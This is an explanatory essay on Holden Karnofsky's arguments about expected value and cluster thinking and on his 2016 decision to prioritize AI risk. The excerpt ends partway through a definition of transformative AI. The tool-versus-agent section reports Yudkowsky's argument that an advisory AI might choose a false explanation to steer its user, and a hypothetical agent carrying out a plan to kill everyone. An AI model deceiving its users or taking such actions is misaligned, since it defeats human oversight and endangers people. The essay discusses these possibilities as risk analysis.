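# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 shift toward prioritizing AI risk, and whether it fits cluster thinking

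## What had Karnofsky argued about expected value before 2016?

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a small number to donors. He later ran the Open Philanthropy Project. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2016 Karnofsky made risks from advanced artificial intelligence one of Open Philanthropy's top priorities. Over the previous five years he had written at length against choosing where to give based on huge but unreliable estimates of expected value, and had criticized an argument for funding an AI-risk charity on those grounds.

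The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of saving five million. The calculation is the same whether the probability is known, as with a fair coin, or guessed.

Pascal's mugging is the standard example of where this can lead. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a stranger in a dark alley offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the stranger can deliver at one in ten quadrillion. He values a happy day and the wallet at one unit each. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 units, compared with 1 for the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. If he had named a smaller probability,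 the mugger could have promised more.

### Rough estimates and priors

Karnofsky's first long statement on expected value was GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). In it, he objected to what he called "explicit expected value" decision-making, which means scoring each option with a formula, many of whose inputs are guesses, and funding whatever scores highest. People who do this usually admit that the result is rough, but argue that it can stand as the expected value because it is as likely to be too low as too high. His examples included people who held that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

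Several of his objections were informal. If people took expected value estimates literally, someone who guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives would have to let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit to save the child. Charities would gain by advertising a high theoretical figure and keeping quiet about their actual operations. Karnofsky had more confidence in these intuitions than in the mathematical argument that followed, and he expected to keep his view even if that argument turned out to be wrong.

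The mathematics starts from online ratings. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an old one has 200 averaging 4.75. Ranking by average puts the new one first, which seems plainly wrong. The site BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's score, each at the site-wide average of 3.66. With those settings, the new restaurant would drop to about 3.97 and the old one only to about 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence, and three real reviews are too few to move it far.

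Charity estimates don't come with a count of reviews. Karnofsky therefore asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the equivalent for an estimate with a margin of error. Suppose one's prior for the good a donation does follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Suppose also that the estimate is *e* and that its error is normal with standard deviation *t*. Bayes's rule, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives an average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance (the standard deviation squared):

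adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Some invented numbers show how large this adjustment can be. Take a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate for one project is 10, with a standard deviation of 1, it gets the same weight as the prior, and the adjusted value is 5.5. If the estimate for a second project is 1,000, a hundred times higher, but with a standard deviation of 1,000, it gets a millionth of the prior's weight, and the adjusted value is about 1.001.

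Karnofsky treated Pascal's mugging as a special case. He gave the prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set both the mugger's claim and its error to X, so that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. The formula then reduces to X/(X²+1). This peaks at one half when X is 1 and then falls, so beyond that point a bigger threat deserves less attention. People who want to be careful often assume a 99.99% chance that the calculation is worthless and multiply X by the remaining 0.0001. Karnofsky thought this was not nearly careful enough, because 0.0001X still grows without limit as X does.

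The result holds only if the error grows in proportion to the claim. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the giving society Giving What We Can, doubted that it should grow so fast in a comment on GiveWell's November 2011 follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Karnofsky answered that any error proportional to the claim produces the same shape, and that proportional error is a fair description of back-of-the-envelope figures, since the chance that the project is no better than average stays about the same however big the figure. His main point in the post was that when information is poor, a donor gains more from checking a charity's story from unrelated angles than from finding a charity with a larger X. One rough estimate can never lift the adjusted value above 0.5, but four independent estimates that agree can lift it to 1, and a hundred can lift it to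 5.

Karnofsky did not reject expected value as a goal in any of these arguments. Ord complained that the August post conflated the goal of maximizing expected value, which few people in the discussion disputed, with the method of calculating it. Amodei replied in the comments on the GiveWell blog that expected value may be the right goal in the abstract but a bad working method, because explicit calculations are too hard to get right, and Karnofsky agreed. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) links the post to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of many noisy estimates to be too high, although Karnofsky did not use the term.

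The difficulty is choosing a prior. BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site changed its number of imaginary reviews, and nobody knows the "average" for charity or even which group of charities to average over. Karnofsky declined to state a prior and relied on judgment instead. GiveWell still works largely this way. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), GiveWell explains that it counts only 13% of the income gain that one trial found from treating children for intestinal worms, and admits that it cannot check whether such adjustments bring it closer to the truth.

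### "Even an infinitesimal chance"

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on making future AI safe and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most of the post concerned the institute itself, including its neglect of what he called "tool" AI and its lack of impressive endorsements. But supporters had often told him that even if the institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that a tiny probability of success would justify donating.

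Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his two 2011 posts. He added that the institute's most prominent people also rejected the argument and wanted support only from donors who found the organization and its reasoning strong. Although he turned down the institute and this style of argument in that 2012 post, he described reducing the risk of global catastrophe, including human extinction, as "a relatively high-potential cause" and put it on GiveWell's research agenda.

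### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Two years later, in the June 2014 GiveWell post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky described the broader outlook behind these judgments. He contrasted two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, one makes a best guess on each question within a single model and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. In cluster thinking, one notes which decision each of several models or perspectives favors, then weighs these conclusions against each other, giving the uncertain ones only limited influence.

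He illustrated the contrast with two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that humans eventually colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates A's lives saved per dollar, halves the figure in case the evidence is too optimistic, and halves it again for doubts about the organization. For B, the sequence thinker multiplies the improvement in the odds of colonization by the value of colonization in lives, then cuts the result successively by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and by 95% because charities like A have the better track record. These adjustments leave a quarter of A's estimate and one eight-thousandth of B's. B still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which is easily possible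 when the estimate counts the lives in a civilization spread across space.

A cluster thinker with the same facts counts the calculation that favors B as one point for B, but a shaky one. A's cost-effectiveness also looks good and is more certain, A seems better run, experts favor it, and similar charities have done well before. The cluster thinker therefore picks A without deciding how likely or valuable space colonization is.

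Karnofsky also relied on three further ideas. Robustness is his word for how likely a view is to stay the same if one learned more or thought better. It differs from precision, so an exact figure can be less robust than a vague judgment. Sandboxing means capping the influence of an uncertain argument, however high the claimed stakes. In his example, a low-certainty case that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a case that it is 10 times as promising. Regression to normality means requiring stronger support for an argument the stranger its practical implications are. For example, a drunk person who has reasoned their way to jumping from a height should distrust the conclusion because it is strange and because they know their judgment is impaired. Recalculating wouldn't help, since they would use the same impaired judgment.

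Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect cluster thinking to produce better decisions. A long chain of reasoning fails if one step is badly wrong or missing. The economist Robin Hanson had justified signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, by giving each of ten necessary conditions a 50% to 80% chance of being met. If the right figure for just one of them were one in 100,000, his estimate would be far too high. Good forecasting systems combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. If one model disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's builders would look for a coding error. When an action's main effects are unforeseen, expert opinion and ordinary moral rules may be better predictors of them than a list of foreseen outcomes.

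The forecasting evidence is probably the strongest of these, but it comes from fields such as finance and political prediction, where forecasters can check their errors. It is less clear that forecasters' habits suit choosing between causes that may differ in importance by many orders of magnitude. Robert Wiblin raised this worry about scale in the comments.

Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking. He favored it for generating, exploring and arguing about ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice between options. He also allowed for some bets on novel ideas that were probably wrong as they stood. He said that changing a cluster thinker's mind requires reducing the uncertainty in an argument, and that showing nobody has found a flaw in it is not enough. By his own account, his mind had already changed in this way. He had at first attributed the views of "long-term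 future" effective altruists on the most worrying global catastrophic risks to naive chains of logic, but had since concluded that these altruists had done more research than he had realized.

### The formula for several models

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), a technical supplement, connects cluster thinking to the 2011 mathematics. It opens with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public, and the investor, who has no real idea of the odds, guesses 50%. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but Karnofsky wanted a framework in which the second $50 would count for less.

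His proposal was to attach a spread to each model. Let model *i* give an action the expected value *eᵢ*. Now imagine that somebody improved the model by adding missing factors and correcting mistakes. The improved figure might be higher or lower, and the standard deviation of where it might land is *uᵢ*, the model's uncertainty. If these distributions are normal and their errors uncorrelated, the models combine to

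overall expected value = (*e₁*/*u₁*² + … + *eₙ*/*uₙ*²) ÷ (1/*u₁*² + … + 1/*uₙ*²)

This is the 2011 formula with more terms. The prior is now one of several models, alongside expert opinion, track records and the explicit calculation. The formula produces sandboxing because a model with a large enough *uᵢ* contributes almost nothing, whatever its *eᵢ*.

Karnofsky used the framework to argue against a specific chain of reasoning, in which a donor hears that a gift will save 10⁵⁰ lives, feels too unsure to put the probability below one in a million, and so calculates an expected 10⁴⁴ lives saved. This reasoning turns modest doubt into near-certainty that the gift is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky argued that a donor that unsure should instead spread their belief about the corrected figure over the whole range from roughly zero to 10⁴⁹. Such a flat distribution barely shifts the donor's general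 expectations about charitable gifts. He still wanted to be someone who would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, for astronomically large N, but he would refuse the same offer from a stranger on the street.

### Objections and replies

Critics had already attacked the normal distribution for its thin tails, which make extreme values almost impossible. Commenting on the November 2011 GiveWell post, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a normal prior puts the chance of a charity being seven standard deviations above the median at one in hundreds of billions. Someone who really held that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than typical charity. Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a long future, then the cheap and successful effort to track large asteroids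 was immensely valuable. Because the prior rules out immensely valuable charities, someone who held it would have to conclude that humanity is doomed, without any evidence about the risks it faces.

Karnofsky conceded that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives saved. He defended a lognormal prior, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, and held that the argument broadly survives even with fatter tails. Ord thought even the lognormal prior's upper tail was too thin. In the 2014 supplement, Karnofsky added that his prior concerned the expected value an action would have under a better-informed model, not its actual outcome. If a naive investor buys 100 stocks, several may soar even though each was a poor bet at the time. This distinction helps his case with smallpox but less with asteroids, where people could see the value of the work in advance.

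How much the shape matters depends on how rough the estimate is. Another illustration uses a logarithmic scale, with a prior centered on 1 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of a factor of ten then adjusts to a midpoint of about 32, compared with 1.001 in the earlier example. If the error is a factor of 1,000, the midpoint is about 2. The claim that very rough estimates should barely move anyone therefore holds up, but less rough estimates should still count for a good deal.

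Russell similarly concludes that allowing for error raises the payoff the mugger has to promise, but that a large enough promise would still make the offer worth accepting. Suppose muggers come in two equally common types, with honesty probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. When he guesses that he has met the more honest type, he should roughly halve his estimate of the mugger's honesty. An offer that seemed to return 1.5 times its cost is then a bad deal, but one that seemed to return 100 times its cost is still a good one.

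A different complaint concerned medians. Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, imagines Alice deciding whether to put $1,000 into a friend's startup. Her own calculation values the stake at $20,000, with a plausible range from $20 to $20 million. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and the opinions of two friends suggest $500. The example reports the median of the combined distribution, the value with half the probability on either side. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, objected that expected value is a mean, and that means and medians come far apart when tails are fat. Karnofsky then added a disclaimer and published both sets of figures in the comments on the GiveWell blog:

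| Alice's own calculation | Combined median | Combined mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As first stated | $961 | $5,289 |
| Wildly more optimistic and more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust (80% chance that the true figure is at least $10,000) | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt read these figures as showing that the wildly optimistic version had more than doubled the mean. In the listed figures, the robust version more than doubled it, and the optimistic one added $21. Karnofsky's conclusion holds in this example on either measure. Cotton-Barratt had a stronger point about the method of combining distributions, which takes a geometric mean of their probability densities. With that method, a nearly flat distribution can fatten the tail of the result and raise its mean without limit. Karnofsky accepted that his conclusions would not hold in every such case.

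Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and former GiveWell employee, tested the formula on a case where one model gives an expected value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula combines these into about 1,089. Beckstead thought this was wrong because, under the second model, the true figure is almost certainly far above 1,000. He would have expected the calculation to assign each model a probability of being right, which gives 5,500 if the two are equally likely. Karnofsky stood by 1,089. He replied that the first model's estimate is much less uncertain, and that the case seems strange only because the two distributions hardly overlap. He also saw models as overlapping ways of looking at one question, so he thought it made little sense to ask which one was true.

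The reply isn't very convincing for this case. A value of 1,089 is almost nine standard deviations above the first model's estimate and 89 standard deviations below the second's, so it is extremely unlikely under both models. Cotton-Barratt drew the more natural conclusion that when two precise models give incompatible estimates, one of them is badly wrong. Still, the counterexample uses two precise models that contradict each other, while Karnofsky built the formula to combine a vague model with more precise ones, where the distributions overlap.

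Beckstead also had a more practical worry that many trivial but certain considerations, such as rudeness or company policy, might outweigh one uncertain warning of a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that certainty limits how much weight an argument can have but does not determine how much it actually has. In his view, extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot when the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly.

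On that reading, a donor may fund work against an unlikely catastrophe, and Karnofsky said so in the supplement. He wrote that his adjustments did not rule out charities with a low chance of averting human extinction, and that a donor who knew the relevant people and issues well enough could be justified in supporting one. MIRI reviewed the piece before publication and asked him to add that it considered the risk it worked on highly probable.

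## What did he say had changed his mind about AI risk?

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described going from a skeptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate of it. The September post summarizes a much longer personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Besides AI, he had changed his mind about the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible, and about how much a project needs feedback to succeed. His view of AI risk changed mainly because he revised his explanation of why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried.

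### The missing experts

Karnofsky first met the argument for AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. It centered on the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making a very powerful AI's goals match human values. He accepted much of it at once. Such systems seemed possible to him in principle and might matter as much as anything in history, and he saw no reason to assume that their goals would suit people. In June 2010, he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off (GiveWell, 2010). He still didn't consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

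He felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who else believed it. He assumed that any important topic probably had a community of credentialed experts, and that if these experts weren't endorsing the Institute's ideas, they most likely had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage. The Institute's staff also struck him as unrealistic, partly because they seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else.

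There were early hints of another explanation. When GiveWell (2011) raised the lack of endorsements in an interview, the Institute's representatives answered that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. But Tallinn had become a donor, and the Institute was seeking support when it told this story. In a published conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn also quoted Google's lead developer of general AI urging other developers to listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011).

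By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found the missing counterargument in the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of tool AI to Karnofsky's 2011 exchange with Tallinn. In the May 2012 critique, Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the user can take, ignore or change by adjusting the settings. By his definition, a tool works out which action would best achieve a measurable aim, given a fixed set of data, and explains the result to a person. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action. *Tools versus agents* (2012) imagines a request to prevent human suffering, for which the plans include curing all diseases and killing everyone. A tool would show the user both plans, while an agent would carry out whichever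 scored higher.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default, because nearly all software already worked that way or easily could. He also thought tools would be much safer, since people could test them and inspect their reasoning before acting on it. The Singularity Institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, and hoped to give it safe goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked its design. Some people told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that developers that reckless wouldn't use the Institute's safety theory either. His friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive, which made it a good candidate for whatever the silent experts had in mind.

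Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that the distinction between tool and agent AI offers less safety than it seems to. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people who can't check the prediction have to take it on faith. Requiring an understandable explanation doesn't solve this, because the system then has to choose what to tell its user. If it scores explanations by whether they lead to good results, it may choose a false one that gets the user to do what it calculates is best. Yudkowsky also denied that software usually waits for approval, pointing to cars that adjust their own stability control and trading programs that place orders in microseconds.

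Yudkowsky also argued that tool AI had not been the obvious solution for prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Peter Norvig. If so, tool AI was unlikely to be the unstated reason their field wasn't worried. Karnofsky came to doubt that explanation only later, because of other evidence.

### What changed between 2013 and 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation" (its term for a brief first look at a cause) of AI risk and talked to a few AI researchers.

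Karnofsky's view had already shifted by June 2014, when his colleague Alexander Berger wrote *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. Berger (2014) reported that most academic AI researchers seemed not to see powerful autonomous AI as a substantial risk. He would normally have deferred to them, but he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers to support their lack of concern. Karnofsky added a comment that he found the cause substantially more promising than Berger did. Karnofsky was trying to learn whether the inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or a failure to act when action might help, and he guessed it was the latter.

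Open Philanthropy's document quotes this part of the note but not an earlier sentence, where Karnofsky said the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact." So the size of the stakes was part of his reasoning in 2014, although the 2016 account of why he changed his mind is mostly about experts.

Karnofsky said the most dramatic change followed the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later in 2014. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, it got a great deal of positive attention, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and none of those from AI researchers used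 his tool–agent distinction. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

Praise from public figures is weak evidence that the book is right. The lack of good replies is stronger evidence, because Karnofsky's theory implied that experts would produce strong counterarguments once they had a reason to engage. But this evidence depends on his own judgment of the replies, on a subject where he had earlier felt unqualified.

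His team paused its investigation to wait for a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Two people attended on the team's behalf. Open Philanthropy (2015) called the conference "a major update" soon afterward, mainly because of the open letter that followed it. The team thought the letter made it fairly clear that a wide range of people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. In 2016, Karnofsky more carefully noted that the letter's wording was broad and didn't clearly endorse the arguments in *Superintelligence*, but he thought that the letter and reports from the conference had disproved his guess about hidden counterarguments.

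He had also learned more about two methods that were producing much of the excitement in AI. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards for the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and his case for tools had depended on that transparency. In 2012 he had considered both problems possible but unlikely. By 2016 he thought the tool approach might still work, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

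These technical lessons are more direct evidence against the tool idea than a book's reception is. If other researchers don't mention an argument, that shows it doesn't explain their views, but the argument could still be correct.

By early 2015 Karnofsky considered value alignment a real risk, but he wasn't yet sure it was a good cause for a new donor. Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on it, and whatever had convinced Karnofsky might have convinced other funders too. Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. During 2015 his team helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research program and commissioned a survey of the field. He also came to expect transformative AI sooner than he had before, which made the cause still more appealing.

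### No field with the relevant expertise

Karnofsky concluded that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. These risks combined technical and social questions, weren't directly connected to any recognizable near-term problem, and didn't fit naturally into any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

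Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a strong counterargument exists. Experts who have studied the question might stay silent 90% of the time when they have such a counterargument, and 30% of the time when they don't. Their silence then raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If nobody has studied the question, silence is about equally likely whether or not a strong counterargument exists, so the probability stays at about 50%.

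The new interpretation therefore removes an objection to the case for AI risk but does not strengthen the case itself. Support still has to come from the arguments Bostrom and MIRI were making, which Karnofsky had found plausible in outline since 2007. A lack of experts also leaves a donor with fewer independent people to find mistakes in those arguments.

Karnofsky wanted to recognize the next such cause faster. He planned to spend more time investigating ideas that sounded important but "wacky", and to require less proof before concluding that an idea lacked support because experts hadn't engaged with it. He still wouldn't bet on any idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly.

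### The effective altruism community

Much of the attention to AI risk had come from people in or near the effective altruism community, so Karnofsky's opinion of them mattered. From 2007 he had found the early members interesting but had given their views little weight, because they had few impressive accomplishments and their arguments seemed to jump from simple logic to very unusual conclusions. His example was Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which concludes in about five pages that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). Friends he tried such arguments on generally found them crazy but hard to refute. Some of the early members thought he was just rejecting whatever sounded absurd. He allowed that this might have been a factor, even a major one, but said he had known of that danger and thought hard about it.

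Karnofsky changed his mind partly because he had more contact with key staff at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. He had thought that his main disagreement with most MIRI supporters was over Pascal's mugging, but he found that these staff made little or no use of infinitesimal probabilities in their arguments. They generally expected to give positive arguments that the key scenarios were fairly likely, which might mean a probability of at least 1% or at least 10%.

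He said a January 2014 discussion had influenced him. In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, the three debated whether risks of extinction deserved separate treatment from other global catastrophes. Karnofsky thought the distinction unimportant, because any unprecedented disaster might permanently end the recent rise in living standards and human power over the environment. He also saw existential risks as "really low probabilities in general." Yudkowsky replied that people worried about existential risk thought there was a pretty high probability that something new and strange, such as self-improving AI, would determine whether humanity ever reached the stars. That estimate can be disputed, but the argument does not rely on huge stakes to make up for a tiny probability.

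Carl Shulman particularly impressed Karnofsky by knowing a great deal and reading the literature about as critically as GiveWell did. When Karnofsky's own team looked for important, neglected and tractable causes, it ended up favoring most of those that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two groups were not independent. Berger wrote in 2014 that most people who compared global catastrophic risks seemed to have connections to effective altruism, and that the team had strong ties to the community.

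He had expected further study to bring him closer to conventional wisdom, particularly the views of people with strong objective accomplishments. Instead, he moved toward the views of effective altruists. He now thought that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about such topics, and that a successful machine learning researcher might never have considered AI's long-term risks.

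### Working without feedback loops

Karnofsky's third change of mind was about feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. In 2007 he thought individual reasoning was extremely unreliable without such loops or competition to weed out failures. AI safety seemed a particularly bad case because its advocates had little chance to test their ideas about a technology that did not exist.

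He became less strict after reading about 100 claimed successes of philanthropy. He found that many had involved fewer feedback loops than he expected and had turned out close to the original plan. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he singled out the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution, in which philanthropists funded the breeding of better crops for poor countries. He admitted that the cases were cherry-picked, but thought that successes this large could make up for many failures.

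He found similar cases outside philanthropy. Bell Labs and the US defense research agency DARPA had produced great value with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, yet his support for abolishing slavery, women's equality and decriminalizing homosexual acts now looked prescient. Many early scientists had been right about a great deal from few facts. Karnofsky also thought that long-term predictions had been somewhat accurate, though far from mostly correct.

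Karnofsky tried to allow for the fact that memorable successes are a biased sample. He doubted that the philanthropic successes were the lucky few among an enormous number of attempts, because many of them came from a few very large foundations. Some scientists had made important contributions in several fields. He also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their specialties, and found fewer than he expected.

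His evidence is enough to refute the fairly extreme view he started with, that doing good requires feedback loops, because a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove it. But it doesn't show how often reasoning succeeds without them. Bentham's record is also a weak guide to AI risk, because it consists of moral judgments, not forecasts about a technology. The record of past forecasters is more relevant, but Karnofsky gave no figures for it and only said he hoped to publish more later.

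He kept much of his old outlook. He still thought that feedback loops were powerful, that projects without them needed more care, and that much of the effective altruism community gave them too little weight. He now thought that simple arguments with surprising conclusions and no clear flaws deserved serious attention, but that it was still unwise to bet on ideas "just because they seem logical and have no obvious flaws." He also thought people with little time to investigate could reasonably prefer GiveWell's top charities, and he rejected the claim that anyone who cared about future generations had to give elsewhere.

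### How reliable is the account?

Karnofsky was describing his change of mind after the fact, and he often qualified his memories with "as I recall" or "I believe." Earlier documents support the main sequence of events. In 2012 he had said that more impressive endorsements might change his view of the Singularity Institute, and the support that later moved him was similar, although it was for the cause rather than the organization. There is much less evidence to check his account of his talks with friends in AI or his reading of history, of which he admitted he had not kept good records.

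The three changes also reinforced each other. He became more willing to trust effective altruists' arguments about AI because he thought better of the community, and he thought better of the community partly because it had recognized AI's importance early. It is easy to count the same evidence twice when reasoning this way. If the reception of *Superintelligence* leads someone to take AI risk more seriously, and therefore to trust effective altruists' judgment more, that added trust shouldn't be a reason to take AI risk more seriously still.

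Karnofsky acknowledged that changes in his social circle had influenced him, but called this a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had introduced him to some of its ideas and people. He said he had little other social contact with the community, though a fair amount of professional contact. Beckstead and Dario Amodei had both commented on a draft of the 2012 critique, so knowing people like them hadn't been enough to change his mind at the time. Still, people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them, and his estimate is hard to test.

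Karnofsky attributed the change mainly to new observations, and did not think he had earlier been stubborn or made an obvious logical error. He called his reasons "far from conclusive" and said his new views might be at least as flawed as the old ones. He would not necessarily consider a reader unreasonable for still holding his 2007 views after reading his account.

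## What was the 2016 case for making AI risk a priority?

In three posts in the spring of 2016, Karnofsky gave his positive reasons for funding work on AI risk ahead of other causes. Open Philanthropy published the first, *Hits-based Giving*, on April 4. It is mostly about how much failure a funder should accept. The two posts that followed in May applied its approach to AI.

### A few large successes

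Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would see them as equally promising. Open Philanthropy would even support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

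Karnofsky suspected that in much of the best philanthropy, a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His evidence included historical cases such as the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. He also thought that philanthropists were well placed to take risks. They have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. Finally, venture capitalists, who also divide a fixed sum among projects with very different outcomes, already rely on a few big wins.

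This approach meant giving up some rules that Karnofsky considered sound elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, because good evidence usually exists only where others have already spent heavily. It also would not defer to experts, whose opinions carry weight in cluster thinking. Karnofsky would still take it as a bad sign if no experts agreed with a grant. Open Philanthropy would accept controversy, grants that it could not fully justify in writing, and some danger of conflicts of interest and "echo chambers". Karnofsky did not want to exclude friends whose opinions he valued. He expected outsiders to see the organization as overconfident and underinformed, and admitted a real risk that they would be right.

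Karnofsky kept several safeguards. Staff would assess each opportunity's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and consider the best and worst plausible results. They would study a field deeply or find someone they trusted who had already done so, and learn why other funders had stayed away. They would also disclose personal connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, and ask colleagues without such connections for their views. He ruled out deception and other breaches of ordinary ethics, however promising the idea. Most of these safeguards depend on the judgment of the people applying them, so outsiders can't easily tell how well they work.

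A list of past successes doesn't show how many failures it took to get them. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published in December, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who could measure the hit rate. Wildeford found hits-based giving plausible but worried that a funder who chose badly would in effect be giving at random, and might do worse than the best global poverty charities. One proposal was to compare the largest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 with their total spending. A volunteer took on a more detailed version, but by August 2017 Wildeford had concluded that the data weren't available. Most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that existed typically started after 2000.

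The funder, Coefficient Giving, has since given a partial answer in *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the 2016 post. It lists successes, such as early support for the protein-design lab of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and disappointments, such as malaria work that has not yet saved lives. It also explains that staff record forecasts for their grants and track the results. However, the selected examples don't show what share of grants succeed. The new version is also more cautious about risk. The organization suspects that its estimates are too high more often than too low, so it treats uncertainty as a practical reason to favor safer grants.

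### What counts as transformative AI

A hits-based funder asks how large the largest possible effect of a cause could be. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI with the most significant changes in history. He defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI would count if it met at least one of these conditions:

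- AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
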